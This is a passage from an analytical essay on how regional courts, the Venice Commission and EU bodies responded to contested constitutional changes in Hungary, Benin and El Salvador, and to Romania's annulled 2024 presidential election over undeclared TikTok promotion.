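The new retirement age required four of the Constitutional Court's 15 judges to leave on 1 September, although Fidesz counts five. One was the court's president, Péter Polt, a former Fidesz politician and chief prosecutor whom critics accuse of blocking investigations into people close to the party.

Tisza's retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges resembles the rule that the Court of Justice condemned in 2012, when Fidesz made ordinary judges retire at 62. Both were general rules that took effect almost at once and removed people a new majority wanted to replace. But Tisza's rule is milder, because constitutional judges had retired at 70 until Fidesz abolished the limit, 70 is a common age across Europe, and the rule affected a handful of judges rather than more than 200.

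The Hungarian Helsinki Committee opposed using an age limit to decide which judges should go. The Committee would instead have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful involvement of the opposition, because it objected to how they got their seats. That is a more honest basis for removal, but also a more drastic one. The Committee accepted that this would be defensible only if parliament also gave the current opposition a real part in choosing the replacements.

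Parliament did not adopt such a rule with the amendment, so Tisza gained the power to fill the vacant seats with its own votes, just as Fidesz had. This makes the comparison with 2012 more troubling than the retirement age does.

The government treated the president of the Kúria, András Zs. Varga, more cautiously than Sulyok. Parliament had elected Varga under rules tailored to him and over the objections of the National Judicial Council, and he had no experience as an ordinary judge. Fazekas and colleagues therefore see a strong case for removing him. The amendment instead lets judges begin a recall. Tisza's statements suggest that removal will require two-thirds of the judges who vote. If so, a president of the Kúria could stay in office even after most of his colleagues had voted against him. The lawyers also worry that many judges will be afraid to take part.

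### Long-serving members of parliament

The 12-year limit on members of parliament is the amendment's weakest provision. Tisza had not announced the limit before the draft appeared, so the party cannot claim that voters approved it. Tisza had no members in the previous parliament, and those first elected in 2026 will reach the limit only in 2038 if each parliament serves its full term. Fidesz says the limit will bar two-thirds of its MPs from standing again. Gergely Gulyás resigned as leader of the Fidesz parliamentary group hours before the vote, saying he would be among them.

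A government can make a reasonable case for term limits in parliament, but not for rushing them through. The limits would first apply at the next election, so they could have waited for the new constitution. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee saw grounds to suspect "purely political motives". It also doubted that the Strasbourg court would accept the limits, because the court requires restrictions on standing for election to address a serious threat to democracy.

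### The Venice Commission's missing opinion

Sulyok sent questions to the Venice Commission on 29 May and added to them on 4 June. He soon announced that the commission would deal with them under an urgent procedure. Barta (2026) reports in *A Velencei Bizottság magyar tagja még az ülésteremben sem lehet ott* that Tamás Lattmann, a Hungarian lawyer, said Fidesz meant to use the case as a communications weapon. Eörsi (2026) writes in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát* that Fidesz disregarded the commission's opinions when it was in government. Both remarks may be fair, but neither affects whether Sulyok's questions were good.

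On 2 July the commission's president, Marta Cartabia, came to Budapest at Magyar's invitation and met him and Sulyok. Magyar said afterwards that the delegation had not criticised the plan to remove Sulyok as president, according to Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President* (2026). The Venice Commission (2026) reported only that the talks had covered its working methods and the timing of the amendment's adoption, in view of Sulyok's pending request. This does not amount to approval, and the commission's members may have hoped that parliament would wait.

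Parliament voted 11 days later. The same day, Sulyok's office announced that the commission had moved his case to the ordinary procedure and would discuss it in October (Népszava, *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben*, 2026). The commission issued no opinion in October, but on the 29th a delegation visited Budapest again and met both opposition parties (Grica, *A Fidesz és a Mi Hazánk is tárgyalt a Velencei Bizottsággal*, 2026). Fidesz gave the delegation a legal analysis concluding that the amendment broke European standards on the rule of law (Gondola, *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát*, 2026).

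The Hungarian government had also asked the commission for advice on making a new constitution. Sereg (2026), in *Nemcsak Sulyok Tamás, hanem a Tisza-kormány kérdéseire is válaszol a Velencei Bizottság*, wrote in late November that the commission would consider the opinion at its 11–12 December session. It had not adopted an opinion by the start of December.

The delay might look like a favour to Tisza, but the commission was usually late with Fidesz too.

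| Amendment | Parliament's vote | Venice Commission's opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Law | 18 April 2011 | Mid-June 2011 | 2 months |
| Fourth Amendment | 11 March 2013 | 14 June 2013 | 3 months |
| Fifteenth Amendment | 14 April 2025 | 9–10 October 2025 | 6 months |
| Seventeenth Amendment | 13 July 2026 | Due 11–12 December 2026 | 5 months |

According to the Venice Commission's *Hungary* (2025), a committee of the Council of Europe's assembly asked for the commission's opinion on the Fifteenth Amendment only after Hungary's parliament had passed it. In 2026 the commission had a request six weeks before the vote. It could have issued a short urgent opinion telling the government at least to publish its reasons and allow more time. The commission missed a rare chance to advise on a Hungarian amendment while the text could still change, and gave Fidesz grounds for complaint.

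### The charge of double standards

Sulyok and Fidesz accuse Tisza of doing what Europe condemned when Fidesz did it. American conservatives have also sided with them. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, McCarthy (2026) questions the removal of the president and argues that Magyar has no mandate to weaken institutions that defended Hungary's sovereignty against Brussels.

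Some facts support the charge. In January 2012 the European Commission opened its case over judges' retirement 16 days after the new rules took effect. In September 2026, three weeks after four constitutional judges had to leave, it announced that it would propose releasing €4.2 billion to Hungary. The EPP, to which Tisza belongs, was already calling for an end to the Article 7 procedure.

But the two decisions involved different legal questions. The 2012 case concerned age discrimination, while the release of the €4.2 billion depended on whether the EU budget was safe from corruption, and none of the conditions concerned Sulyok. It is also fairest to compare Tisza's treatment with that of Fidesz in its early years in power, rather than its last. Between 2010 and 2013 the European Commission sued over two narrow employment matters but not over the enlargement of the Constitutional Court.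 The EPP protected Fidesz then as it supports Tisza now, so the bias seems to favour members of a large party group rather than opponents of Orbán.

The European Commission could now show that it applies the same rules to both. In its December 2025 ruling on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU Treaty's requirement of independent courts extends to constitutional courts. The ruling gives the Commission a basis, which it lacked when Fidesz packed Hungary's court, for examining the early departure of the four judges from that court. The Commission might well decide that restoring an earlier age limit is lawful, but publishing its reasons would do more for its credibility than leaving the question to Fidesz.

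### Telling repair from capture

A guarantor could insist that every official be allowed to serve out a full term, but this seemingly neutral rule favours the party that captures the offices first, because its appointees stay on after it loses. The opposite rule, that a new majority may remove anyone who served a captured system, is no better, because every new majority could claim that its predecessor had captured the system. Fidesz, for example, presented its own constitution as a break with the communist past.

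The Venice Commission suggested a middle course in a March 2026 opinion on the status of Poland's judges. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's summary, protection from removal exists to preserve the rule of law, so a government may set it aside when it obstructs restoring the rule of law. The government must then give clear public reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm to the people concerned and have an independent procedure for choosing their successors.

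By that standard Sulyok's removal falls short. The government gave few reasons and consulted for five days. Parliament chooses the next president under the existing rules, so Tisza can decide alone. Magyar said he wanted a candidate all sides could accept, but the amendment does not require one. These are faults of procedure, and the government could have corrected nearly all of them by waiting a month or two. With the August deadline approaching, it might have had to accept Sulyok's referrals in the meantime.

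Procedure is not enough by itself, however, because a patient party with good lawyers could consult for a year and still entrench itself. A guarantor also has to ask of each provision whether it makes the current majority easier or harder to check and replace. The Seventeenth Amendment gives mixed answers:

- Letting the Constitutional Court review tax laws and choose its own president limits Tisza as much as anyone.
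- Reducing the number of cardinal laws costs Tisza nothing while it holds two-thirds of the seats, but it will let a successor with an ordinary majority govern. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee was less sure about dropping the requirement for laws on bodies such as the audit office, which a simple majority could then weaken.
- Removing the president and four judges takes away checks on Tisza and lets it choose the replacements.
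- The 12-year limit removes experienced opponents at the next election and leaves Tisza's newcomers alone until 2038.

A guarantor that worked this way could welcome the first two changes, demand safeguards for the third and reject the last. It would apply the same standard to Tisza that it should have applied to Fidesz, even if its overall verdict were milder. The losing side would still call it biased, sometimes with reason, because judging changes by their effects involves a lot of discretion. The guarantor can best protect against this by asking the same questions in public each time and answering them before parliament votes.

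The next test will be the new constitution. According to Fazekas and colleagues, the government has promised wide consultation and a referendum, and has said that drafting would begin in September and last a year or more. The government has consulted the Venice Commission near the start of the process, whereas Fidesz consulted it shortly before the vote in 2011. The commission's advice is still not binding, and the governing party can adopt the whole text with its own 141 votes.

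## Benin and El Salvador: regional human rights courts outside Europe

In late 2020 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights twice ordered Benin to repeal a constitutional amendment, but Benin kept it. None of the European judgments on Hungary and Poland included such an order. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that indefinite presidential re-election is contrary to the American Convention on Human Rights. El Salvador's parliament still amended the constitution to allow it in 2025, and the government has kept the amendment.

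### Benin's parliament without an opposition

Changing Benin's constitution without a referendum requires the votes of four-fifths of the members of the National Assembly. President Patrice Talon, who took office in 2016, tried to revise the constitution in 2017 but fell a few votes short because his opponents still held enough seats to stop him.

After an electoral reform shortly before the April 2019 election, two parties close to President Talon took all 83 seats in Benin's parliament, as Ardito (2021) recounts in *Il “national consensus” come diritto umano e principio costituzionale*. According to the applicant in *Houngue Eric Noudehouenou v. Republic of Benin* (2020), a case before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Constitutional Court excluded every opposition party for lacking a certificate of compliance with a new law on political parties, although the electoral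 code did not list the certificate as a document candidates needed. Independents could not stand either.

In October 2019 Talon held a three-day political dialogue. The government said it had invited every party, while critics said the main opposition parties were absent. Ten deputies then introduced a constitutional revision under an emergency procedure, and the assembly passed it unanimously around 1 November. The revision barred independents from parliamentary and local elections and required presidential candidates to find sponsors among the deputies and mayors.

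The Constitutional Court approved the revision on 6 November, and Talon promulgated it the next day. The court's president, Joseph Djogbénou, drafted the decision himself. He was a friend of Talon's and, as Talon's justice minister, had defended earlier plans for a revision. The revision met Benin's four-fifths threshold, which was higher than Hungary's, but such a threshold protects the opposition only if the opposition can get onto the ballot.

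### The rule of national consensus

Benin joined the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance in 2012. Article 10(2) of the charter requires constitutional amendments to rest on "national consensus", obtained by referendum if necessary. A citizen who asked for anonymity sued Benin under this article a week after it promulgated a constitutional revision. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which sits in Arusha, Tanzania, decided his case, *XYZ v. Benin*, on 27 November 2020.

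The African Court lets any citizen sue in the public interest if their state has accepted such cases. The applicant therefore did not have to prove that Benin's constitutional revision had harmed him personally, and the court could review the entire revision. In Strasbourg, by contrast, András Baka could complain about losing his post, but not about Hungary's new constitution as a whole.

Benin argued that it had followed its own amendment procedure, which treats a parliamentary vote as equivalent to a referendum. It said the people had debated the changes through the deputies who represented them.

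The African Court relied partly on Benin's own law. In 2006, Benin's Constitutional Court struck down an amendment by which deputies extended their own terms, and declared national consensus a principle of constitutional rank. In 2010, it explained that consensus means finding, without a vote, the solution that satisfies the greatest number of people, and does not require unanimity. By relying on these precedents, the African Court could avoid the charge that foreigners were imposing a standard Benin had never accepted.

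The African Court held that agreement among deputies counts towards consensus only if they "truly represent the various forces or sections of the society". All of Benin's deputies belonged to the president's camp, so their unanimous vote showed agreement only within that camp. The Court said the government should have consulted people of different opinions beforehand or, if necessary, held a referendum afterwards.

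The court ordered Benin to repeal the revision, and the electoral code that followed it, "before any election". It also found that the Constitutional Court was not independent, because the president and the assembly's leaders could renew its judges' five-year terms as they pleased. But it rejected the complaint that Djogbénou was biased, because the applicant had not shown that his remarks as minister in 2017 concerned the same provisions.

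In *Houngue* a week later, the court repeated its main finding. Benin argued that a constitution is the supreme expression of sovereignty and that no court may amend it. The judges replied that they could test any national law against the treaties Benin had ratified. Since the whole revision lacked consensus, they saw no need to examine the ban on independents or the sponsorship rule.

The consensus rule is vague because the judgments do not specify whom a government must consult or how many people must agree. Requiring the opposition's consent would let it block any reform by boycott, while requiring only consultation would let a government hold hearings and ignore them. Benin was an easy case because the government's opponents had been shut out of parliament. The rule is less convincing for Hungary, where the governing parties also amended the constitution with only their own votes, but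 in parliaments that included an elected opposition.

The court gave judgment about a year after the revision, which was quick by Strasbourg standards, but it missed an earlier chance to intervene. In April 2020 it refused to suspend the revision, finding that the applicant had shown neither extreme urgency nor a risk of irreparable harm. He then could not stand as an independent in that year's local elections. In November the court recognised this as an injury and awarded him a token one CFA franc.

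### Benin ignores the judgments and closes the door

Individuals can sue a state in the African Court only if the state has made a separate declaration accepting such cases. Benin made its declaration in February 2016 and withdrew it on 25 March 2020, months before the judgments on the revision. It had already lost a case brought by Sébastien Ajavon, a businessman and opponent of Talon whom a special court had sentenced to 20 years in prison. The African Court first told Benin to suspend the sentence and then, in March 2019, found that Benin had violated Ajavon's rights (Castro 2021).

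The withdrawal took effect after a year and did not end pending cases, so *XYZ* and *Houngue* went ahead, but Benin repealed nothing. Armand Bognon, a citizen, asked Benin's own judges to declare that the president, the government and the electoral commission had broken the constitution by disregarding the African Court.

The Constitutional Court of Benin (2021), with Djogbénou presiding, turned him down on 4 March 2021. It said that it had no power to make the government carry out the African Court's decisions, and that its own rulings prevailed over those of a regional court because the treaties such courts apply rank below the constitution. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal took a similar position against the EU seven months later. Like the Tribunal, Benin's court had a stake in the outcome, because the African Court had found that Benin's court was not independent.

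Five weeks after that ruling, Benin held its presidential election under the revised rules, and Talon won with about 86 per cent of the vote. A later applicant told the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights that Benin had not carried out ten of the court's orders and judgments.

On 14 November 2025 parliament revised the constitution again, lengthening the president's and deputies' terms from five years to seven and creating a senate. Opponents, including deputies of the party Les Démocrates, filed sixteen appeals, but the Constitutional Court upheld the whole text in December, according to Benin Web TV (2025). Benin still had to comply with the duty to seek national consensus, but its citizens could no longer sue over a breach. Another African state or the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights could in principle have done so.

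### The Inter-American Court states the law in advance

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in San José, Costa Rica, addressed presidential term limits in Advisory Opinion OC-28/21 of 7 June 2021, before El Salvador removed its own. Judges in Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia had set aside their countries' limits, reasoning that term limits violate the right to vote and to stand for election. Colombia had asked the court whether human rights law protects re-election in this way, and what happens to a state's obligations if it lets a president stay in office indefinitely.

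The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found no human right to unlimited re-election. No treaty mentions one, and only four countries in the region allowed the practice, too few to establish a custom. A term limit does restrict the right to stand for office, so the court applied its usual test for restrictions. The law must set the limit clearly and for a legitimate purpose, the limit must serve that purpose, no milder measure may work as well, and the harm to the right must be proportionate. The judges accepted preventing one person from holding on to power as a legitimate purpose, and they thought the harm was small because voters can still choose another candidate from the president's party.

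The court went further and held that states with presidential systems must set some limit on a president's time in office. The longer a president stays, the more chances they have to appoint judges and the officials who supervise the government. Opposition parties weaken when they see no prospect of winning, and the incumbent's advantage in publicity and public resources grows with time.

The court held that majorities and their representatives may not change the rules on access to power to benefit whoever holds it. It said the greatest danger to the region's democracies was "the gradual erosion of democratic safeguards" rather than a sudden coup. Each state could still decide how many terms to allow. The opinion did not cover parliamentary systems, so it would not have applied to a prime minister like Orbán.

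Two of the seven judges dissented. One of them, Patricio Pazmiño Freire, objected that the majority had treated the Inter-American Democratic Charter, a 2001 declaration by the region's governments, as though it were a human rights treaty. He also thought the court had rewritten Colombia's question and prejudged a pending case against Nicaragua. His first objection has some force, because the American Convention guarantees periodic elections but does not mention term limits, and the majority relied heavily on the Charter and a 1959 declaration to fill the gap.

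### El Salvador removes its term limits

El Salvador's 1983 constitution banned consecutive presidential terms in six provisions. One made any breach of the rule on presidential alternation a ground for insurrection, and another forbade amending that rule, according to Olmedo (2025) in *From Term Limits to No Limits*.

On 1 May 2021 El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, removed all the judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. It gave them no hearing and appointed replacements the same day, without following the constitution's selection procedure. The Inter-American Court announced its opinion, *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration* (2021), on 13 August. Three weeks later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again, reasoning that the ban on reelection applied to the previous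 president and not to the sitting one.

This ruling did not directly contradict the advisory opinion, because it allowed Bukele one more consecutive term rather than an unlimited number. He won that term in 2024. To serve more terms, he needed to amend the constitution, a slow procedure in which one assembly had to approve an amendment by a simple majority and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas reforms Constitution despite timeline prohibitions* (2024) explains that the old Constitutional Chamber had also ruled that voters must learn of a proposed amendment before they elect the assembly that will ratify it.

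| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | The outgoing assembly approves a faster amendment procedure at its last session | 66 of 84 members in favour |
| 29 January 2025 | The new assembly ratifies the faster procedure | 57 to 3 |
| 31 July 2025 | The same assembly approves and ratifies indefinite re-election | 57 to 3 |

The first figure comes from La Prensa Gráfica's *Legislative Assembly changes how Constitution can be amended* (2024), the second from EFE's *El Salvador Congress ratifies reform for fast track changes to Constitution* (2025) and the third from AP (2025). The outgoing assembly voted after the country had elected the next one, so voters had no say in the new procedure.

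The new procedure lets a single assembly amend the constitution with the votes of three-quarters of its members. This raised the required vote but removed the need for an election between votes by two assemblies. Bukele's side could easily meet the higher threshold because it held 57 of the 60 seats in the new assembly. EFE reports that the ruling party wanted tools for a world that changes quickly. Under the old procedure, the amendments of July 2025 would have had to wait for the assembly elected in 2027.

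Those amendments took three hours and 47 minutes to pass. Besides allowing indefinite re-election, they lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of voting, so a candidate can win without a majority. International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025) notes that they also cut Bukele's current term from five years to three, which lets him stand again in 2027.

When the assembly changed the procedure for amending the constitution, it kept the ban on amending the rule of presidential alternation. Olmedo argues that the July amendments were therefore unconstitutional under the regime's own text. Unlike in Hungary, then, domestic law supported the outside critic's position. This made little difference because the assembly had already replaced the judges who could have enforced that law.

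### Protests and unused sanctions

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR), which investigates complaints and decides which ones to send to the court, called the July amendments a "serious setback" and asked El Salvador to reconsider them. The government replied that the criticism was premature and that the assembly had followed the established procedure in full exercise of national sovereignty. El Salvador Now (2025) reproduces both statements.

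In October 2025, more than four years after El Salvador's constitutional judges were removed, the IACHR told the human rights group Cristosal that the commission's annual report would examine the removal, according to El Salvador Now's *IACHR analysis of justices removal sets precedent* (2025). A binding judgment can take much longer. Honduras replaced several of its constitutional judges in 2012, and the Inter-American Court did not rule against it until 2023.

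Taking a complaint abroad can also be dangerous. In November 2024, the constitutional lawyer Enrique Anaya spoke at an IACHR hearing on El Salvador's institutions. Police arrested him the following June, after he criticised the government on television. The IACHR (2025) addressed his case in a resolution on protective measures.

Governments controlled the harsher penalties. Under the Inter-American Democratic Charter, the Organization of American States (OAS) can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote if its democratic order has broken down and diplomacy has failed. WOLA (2021), a research and advocacy group in Washington, urged the United States and other members to consider invoking the article that starts this process. Olmedo was still calling for the same step four years later.

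The secretary general of the Community of Democracies (2025), an association of states, described the July amendments as "a grave threat to democracy". Larger powers were less critical. The United States had condemned the 2021 ruling that let Bukele run again, but Olmedo cites press reports that it supported the 2025 amendments and that the EU merely took note of them. The OAS needs fewer votes to suspend a member than the EU needs under Article 7, but a lower threshold evidently does not by itself make governments willing to act.

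The African Union can also suspend a member, and the applicants in both Benin cases tried to use this power. The African Charter on Democracy treats an amendment that infringes the principles of democratic change of government as an unconstitutional seizure or retention of power, which the Union may punish. Houngue invoked this provision, but the court considered the point moot once it had found a lack of consensus. The applicant in *XYZ* asked the court to refer Benin to the Union's Peace and Security Council for sanctions, but the judgment contains no such referral. The court had no money to withhold, and it did not use its one argument for involving the body that controlled membership rights.

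### How broad the agreement was, and what the amendment does

The African rule concerns how widely a country agreed to an amendment, while the American opinion concerns its effect on political competition, so each would cover some changes that the other might not.

Benin's 2019 revision kept a two-term presidential limit, so it did not breach the Inter-American Court's rule on re-election. It might still have breached the wider principle against changing the rules of access to power to benefit incumbents, because only deputies and mayors could sponsor a presidential candidate and President Talon's allies held every seat in parliament. El Salvador's 2025 changes would probably also fail the African Court's test, since the assembly passed them in an afternoon without public consultation.

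The difference between the two rules would be clearer in a case involving a referendum. The African Court accepts a referendum as one way to reach consensus, so a popular president might satisfy its rule by asking voters to abolish his term limit. The Inter-American Court would object even to a referendum like the one Hugo Chávez won in Venezuela in 2009, because it does not let a majority decide the matter. The Inter-American rule is therefore harder to evade, but it covers only abuses that the judges have identified in advance, whereas the African rule can apply to any amendment that the government pushed through alone.

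The African rule also gives outside judges less room to choose a country's institutions. They can send an amendment back for wider discussion without deciding whether a sponsorship rule is fair. But a government could consult everyone, hold a referendum with biased media coverage and adopt the same text. A guarantor would do better to apply both tests, as the Venice Commission often does when it criticises an amendment's haste as well as its content.

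### The defence that the government is popular

Bukele has a stronger claim to popular support than most leaders who remove term limits. He won a landslide in 2024, after the murder rate had collapsed during a campaign of mass arrests. In polling that Olmedo cites, 67.3 per cent of Salvadorans said they had some or a lot of confidence in him. However, 57.9 per cent thought criticising him or the government was likely to bring them trouble, so some who expressed confidence may not have felt free to answer otherwise.

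El Salvador's government argues that allowing re-election does not impose a president on the country, because voters can still reject him. The Inter-American Court replies that rights limit what a majority may decide, and that an incumbent's advantages make later elections less fair. This reply is persuasive for a president's fifth or sixth term but less so for his third. A term limit also takes a real choice away from voters, and electing someone else from Bukele's party will not satisfy people who trust him rather than the party.

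Popularity is a poor excuse for how the assembly passed the amendment, though. Under the old procedure, the 2027 election would have fallen between approval and ratification, so a government confident of its support could have campaigned on the amendment and waited. Popularity also does not justify dismissing judges without a hearing. Benin's government could hardly use this defence, because voters in the 2019 parliamentary election had no opposition party to choose.

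### Leaving a court's jurisdiction

Benin stopped individuals and campaign groups from suing it directly in the African Court, but remained a party to the court's founding protocol and a member of the African Union. Rwanda had done the same in 2016 and Tanzania in 2019, and Côte d'Ivoire followed in 2020. Since citizens and campaigners bring nearly all the court's cases, this removed most of the risk that the court would rule against Benin.

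Venezuela went further by denouncing the American Convention on Human Rights in September 2012, under Chávez. The denunciation took effect a year later, but the Inter-American Court can still hear cases about what Venezuela did before then. An advisory opinion gave El Salvador much less reason to leave, because it contained no order that the government had to obey or openly defy.

European governments find it harder to escape their regional courts. Since 1998 every party to the European Convention on Human Rights has had to accept individual complaints, so a state that wants to stop them must leave the Convention and, in practice, the Council of Europe. A state can escape the Court of Justice only by leaving the EU and giving up its market and subsidies. Hungary and Poland delayed and disobeyed judgments, but neither left.

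Benin withdrew individual access to the African Court eight months before the court ruled on its constitution. At the time of the withdrawal, the court had mainly defended one government opponent's rights in a criminal case, so more cautious judgments on the constitutional revision would not have prevented it. Benin's experience therefore does not show that regional courts should avoid ruling on constitutions to keep governments from withdrawing. The African Union could have made individual access a condition of joining the court, as the Council of Europe does, but many African governments have never accepted individual complaints and might have refused to join.

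## Romania 2024 and Hungary 2026: online manipulation of elections

A party that wins a two-thirds majority by manipulating voters can then amend the constitution by the correct procedure, so its opponents have to challenge the election itself. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, after the intelligence services reported a covert campaign on TikTok. No body outside Romania had the power to annul it. In Hungary's 2026 campaign, the governing party and its supporters posted large numbers of AI-generated videos on social media, but the party lost the election.

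### The first round and its annulment

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly came first on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 per cent of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, finished second, fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The top two were due to meet in a run-off on 8 December.

Two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence services' notes on the campaign. On 6 December the court, acting on its own initiative, unanimously annulled the whole election. Iohannis was to stay in office until voters elected a successor.

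The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the judges' reasons. Posts promoting Georgescu lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election material, and TikTok's algorithms had spread them aggressively. He had also declared no campaign spending, which the judges thought impossible for a campaign of that size. They also cited the manipulative use of artificial intelligence, but did not describe how anyone had used it.

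### What the evidence supports

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the declassified notes described an effort to recruit thousands of TikTok users to promote Georgescu, and alleged that one user had paid influencers $381,000. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections* (2024) reported an allegation that the undeclared promotion was worth over €1 million. TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and AUR, a radical-right party, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*.

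| Claim | Public evidence | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for Georgescu lacked election labels | The posts themselves | Whether his team was responsible for posts by other people |
| Coordinated accounts promoted him | The intelligence notes and TikTok's own report | Who directed the accounts, and how many votes they won him |
| Other people paid for promotion that he did not declare | The alleged payments and his declaration of no spending | Where all the money came from, and whether he knew about it |
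| Russia organised the campaign | Similarities to earlier Russian operations | Whether Moscow gave orders or money, since the notes offered no direct proof |

Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition that had its own presidential candidate. The declassified notes had compared this campaign with a Russian operation in Ukraine. The party acknowledged commissioning it but denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. The case shows how easily investigators can mistake the source of an online campaign when they have only days to examine it, although Georgescu may still have benefited from undeclared support.

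Nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so roughly one in six of his voters would have had to stay at home for him to miss the run-off. That would be a large effect for a few weeks of videos, though not an impossible one. The contest for second place was so close that a tiny effect on other candidates' voters could have changed who faced him.

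The rerun took place on 4 and 18 May 2025, and Georgescu was barred from standing (Brussels Signal, 2025). George Simion, AUR's leader, won the first round with about 41 per cent. He and Georgescu had together won almost 37 per cent the previous November, so most of the demand for such a candidate evidently did not depend on one covert campaign. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the run-off with 53.6 per cent.

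### When a court may annul an election

A week after the annulment, the president of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may annul an election. The *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) appeared on 27 January, more than three months before the rerun. In it, the commission set out general standards but declined to examine the facts or judge the Romanian decision.

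The commission treats annulment as a last resort. A court must find clearly established irregularities so serious that they may have influenced the outcome. The commission thought that requiring proof that they did would be "too high a hurdle", but the doubts about the result must be genuine and objective. Many small irregularities can together be enough. The harm from annulling the vote must also be less than the harm from letting it stand.

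The commission distinguishes a campaign's messages from how its backers fund and spread them. Political messages generally fall under freedom of expression, and the commission found it hard to see how their content could justify an annulment. But breaking the rules on campaign finance and transparency could justify one, and support from foreign states or private groups counts as much as a candidate's own misconduct. A judge still has to identify the rule that someone broke, because doing well on social media is not in itself illegal.

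A court would have little reason to annul the victory of a party that used AI to write thousands of persuasive but lawful messages and declared what it spent. The victory would be more vulnerable to annulment if the party hid the cost or ran the messages through fake accounts. The commission has also suggested that states may ban some forms of paid political advertising during elections, particularly AI-based microtargeting. Such a ban helps only if parliament has passed it before the campaign.

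The commission wants the law to let a court act without a complaint only in exceptional cases. The candidates affected must be able to submit evidence and arguments. A court that starts the case itself must explain why it believes the irregularities may have affected the result, since no applicant carries the burden of proof. It must not rely only on classified intelligence, because voters could not check its reasoning.

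Romania's decision falls short of several of these standards. The court gave Georgescu no opportunity to answer the accusations, and it reversed its own earlier decision two days after the notes became public. The declassified notes contained the intelligence services' conclusions rather than evidence that outsiders could test. The Venice Commission also lists Romania among the countries whose law appears to require, for an annulment, that irregularities more likely than not affected the result, but the Constitutional Court did not estimate how likely this was.

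*Venice Commission*, a commentary by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that the annulment breached the Venice Commission's procedural standards. The group wanted the court to reconsider. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) had called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" the day after the court issued it.

The judges had some defence, because the run-off was two days away and a proper inquiry would have taken months, during which Georgescu might have become president. The Venice Commission accepts that campaign rules lose their force if no judge can remedy a gross violation. But the judges could have held a short hearing and published a fuller account of the evidence, even if that meant postponing the run-off. Their haste gave many voters reason to think the establishment had cancelled a result it disliked.

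The Venice Commission points to Norway as a model for dealing with cyber-attacks and disinformation. There, two-thirds of parliament can order a new election if an extraordinary event has kept many people from voting. The rule does not cover voters who were merely misled. A wider version would be dangerous in a country where one party already held two-thirds of the seats, because that party could use it to cancel its own defeat.

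### Why Strasbourg turned Georgescu away

Georgescu applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024 and asked it to suspend the annulment. The judges unanimously refused in January 2025, according to G4Media's *Romanian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu loses bid at European Human Rights Court*. In a decision published on 6 March 2025, three judges unanimously declared the whole application inadmissible.

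The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether the annulment was justified, because the Convention's right to free elections covers only "the choice of the legislature". A president might count as part of the legislature if he could initiate laws or had wide power to control them, but Romania's president can only ask parliament to reconsider a law once or refer it to the Constitutional Court. The European Court also did not consider the merits of Georgescu's strongest argument, that he had been unable to answer the accusations, because the right to a fair trial covers civil rights and criminal charges, and standing for president is a political right.

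The obstacle would not apply to a parliamentary election, which is the kind a party must win to amend most constitutions. The court already requires states to handle disputes over such elections fairly and give proper reasons. It could rule against a state whose judges ignored serious evidence of manipulation or annulled a result over trivial faults. But a judgment years later would not remove the members who had already voted for the amendments.

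### The case against TikTok

The European Commission's Romanian case concerns TikTok. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Romania Insider's *EC opens proceedings against TikTok for election risks after Romanian presidential elections* reports that the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data related to election risks on 5 December 2024, the day before the annulment. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 December.

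The Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop manipulation of its recommendations, and how it handled political advertising. According to EU Law Radar, one concern is that weak Romanian-language moderation allowed manipulation. TikTok denies wrongdoing and says it does not accept paid political advertisements.

Almost two years later the Commission had still not announced a finding. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 8 October 2026 that it was requesting a large amount of evidence from TikTok and that other European elections might supply more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). In November the Commission did reach a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommendations, but it concerned users' mental health rather than elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily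 finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

The Commission needs time to build a case that will survive a court challenge, and Regnier stressed that it does not try to decide who should win an election. But even a prompt fine would have penalised TikTok without changing the election result. The Commission could help most by obtaining data on suspicious accounts and publishing it within days. Romania's judges had little reliable information about how many people the campaign had reached, and TikTok was best placed to supply it.

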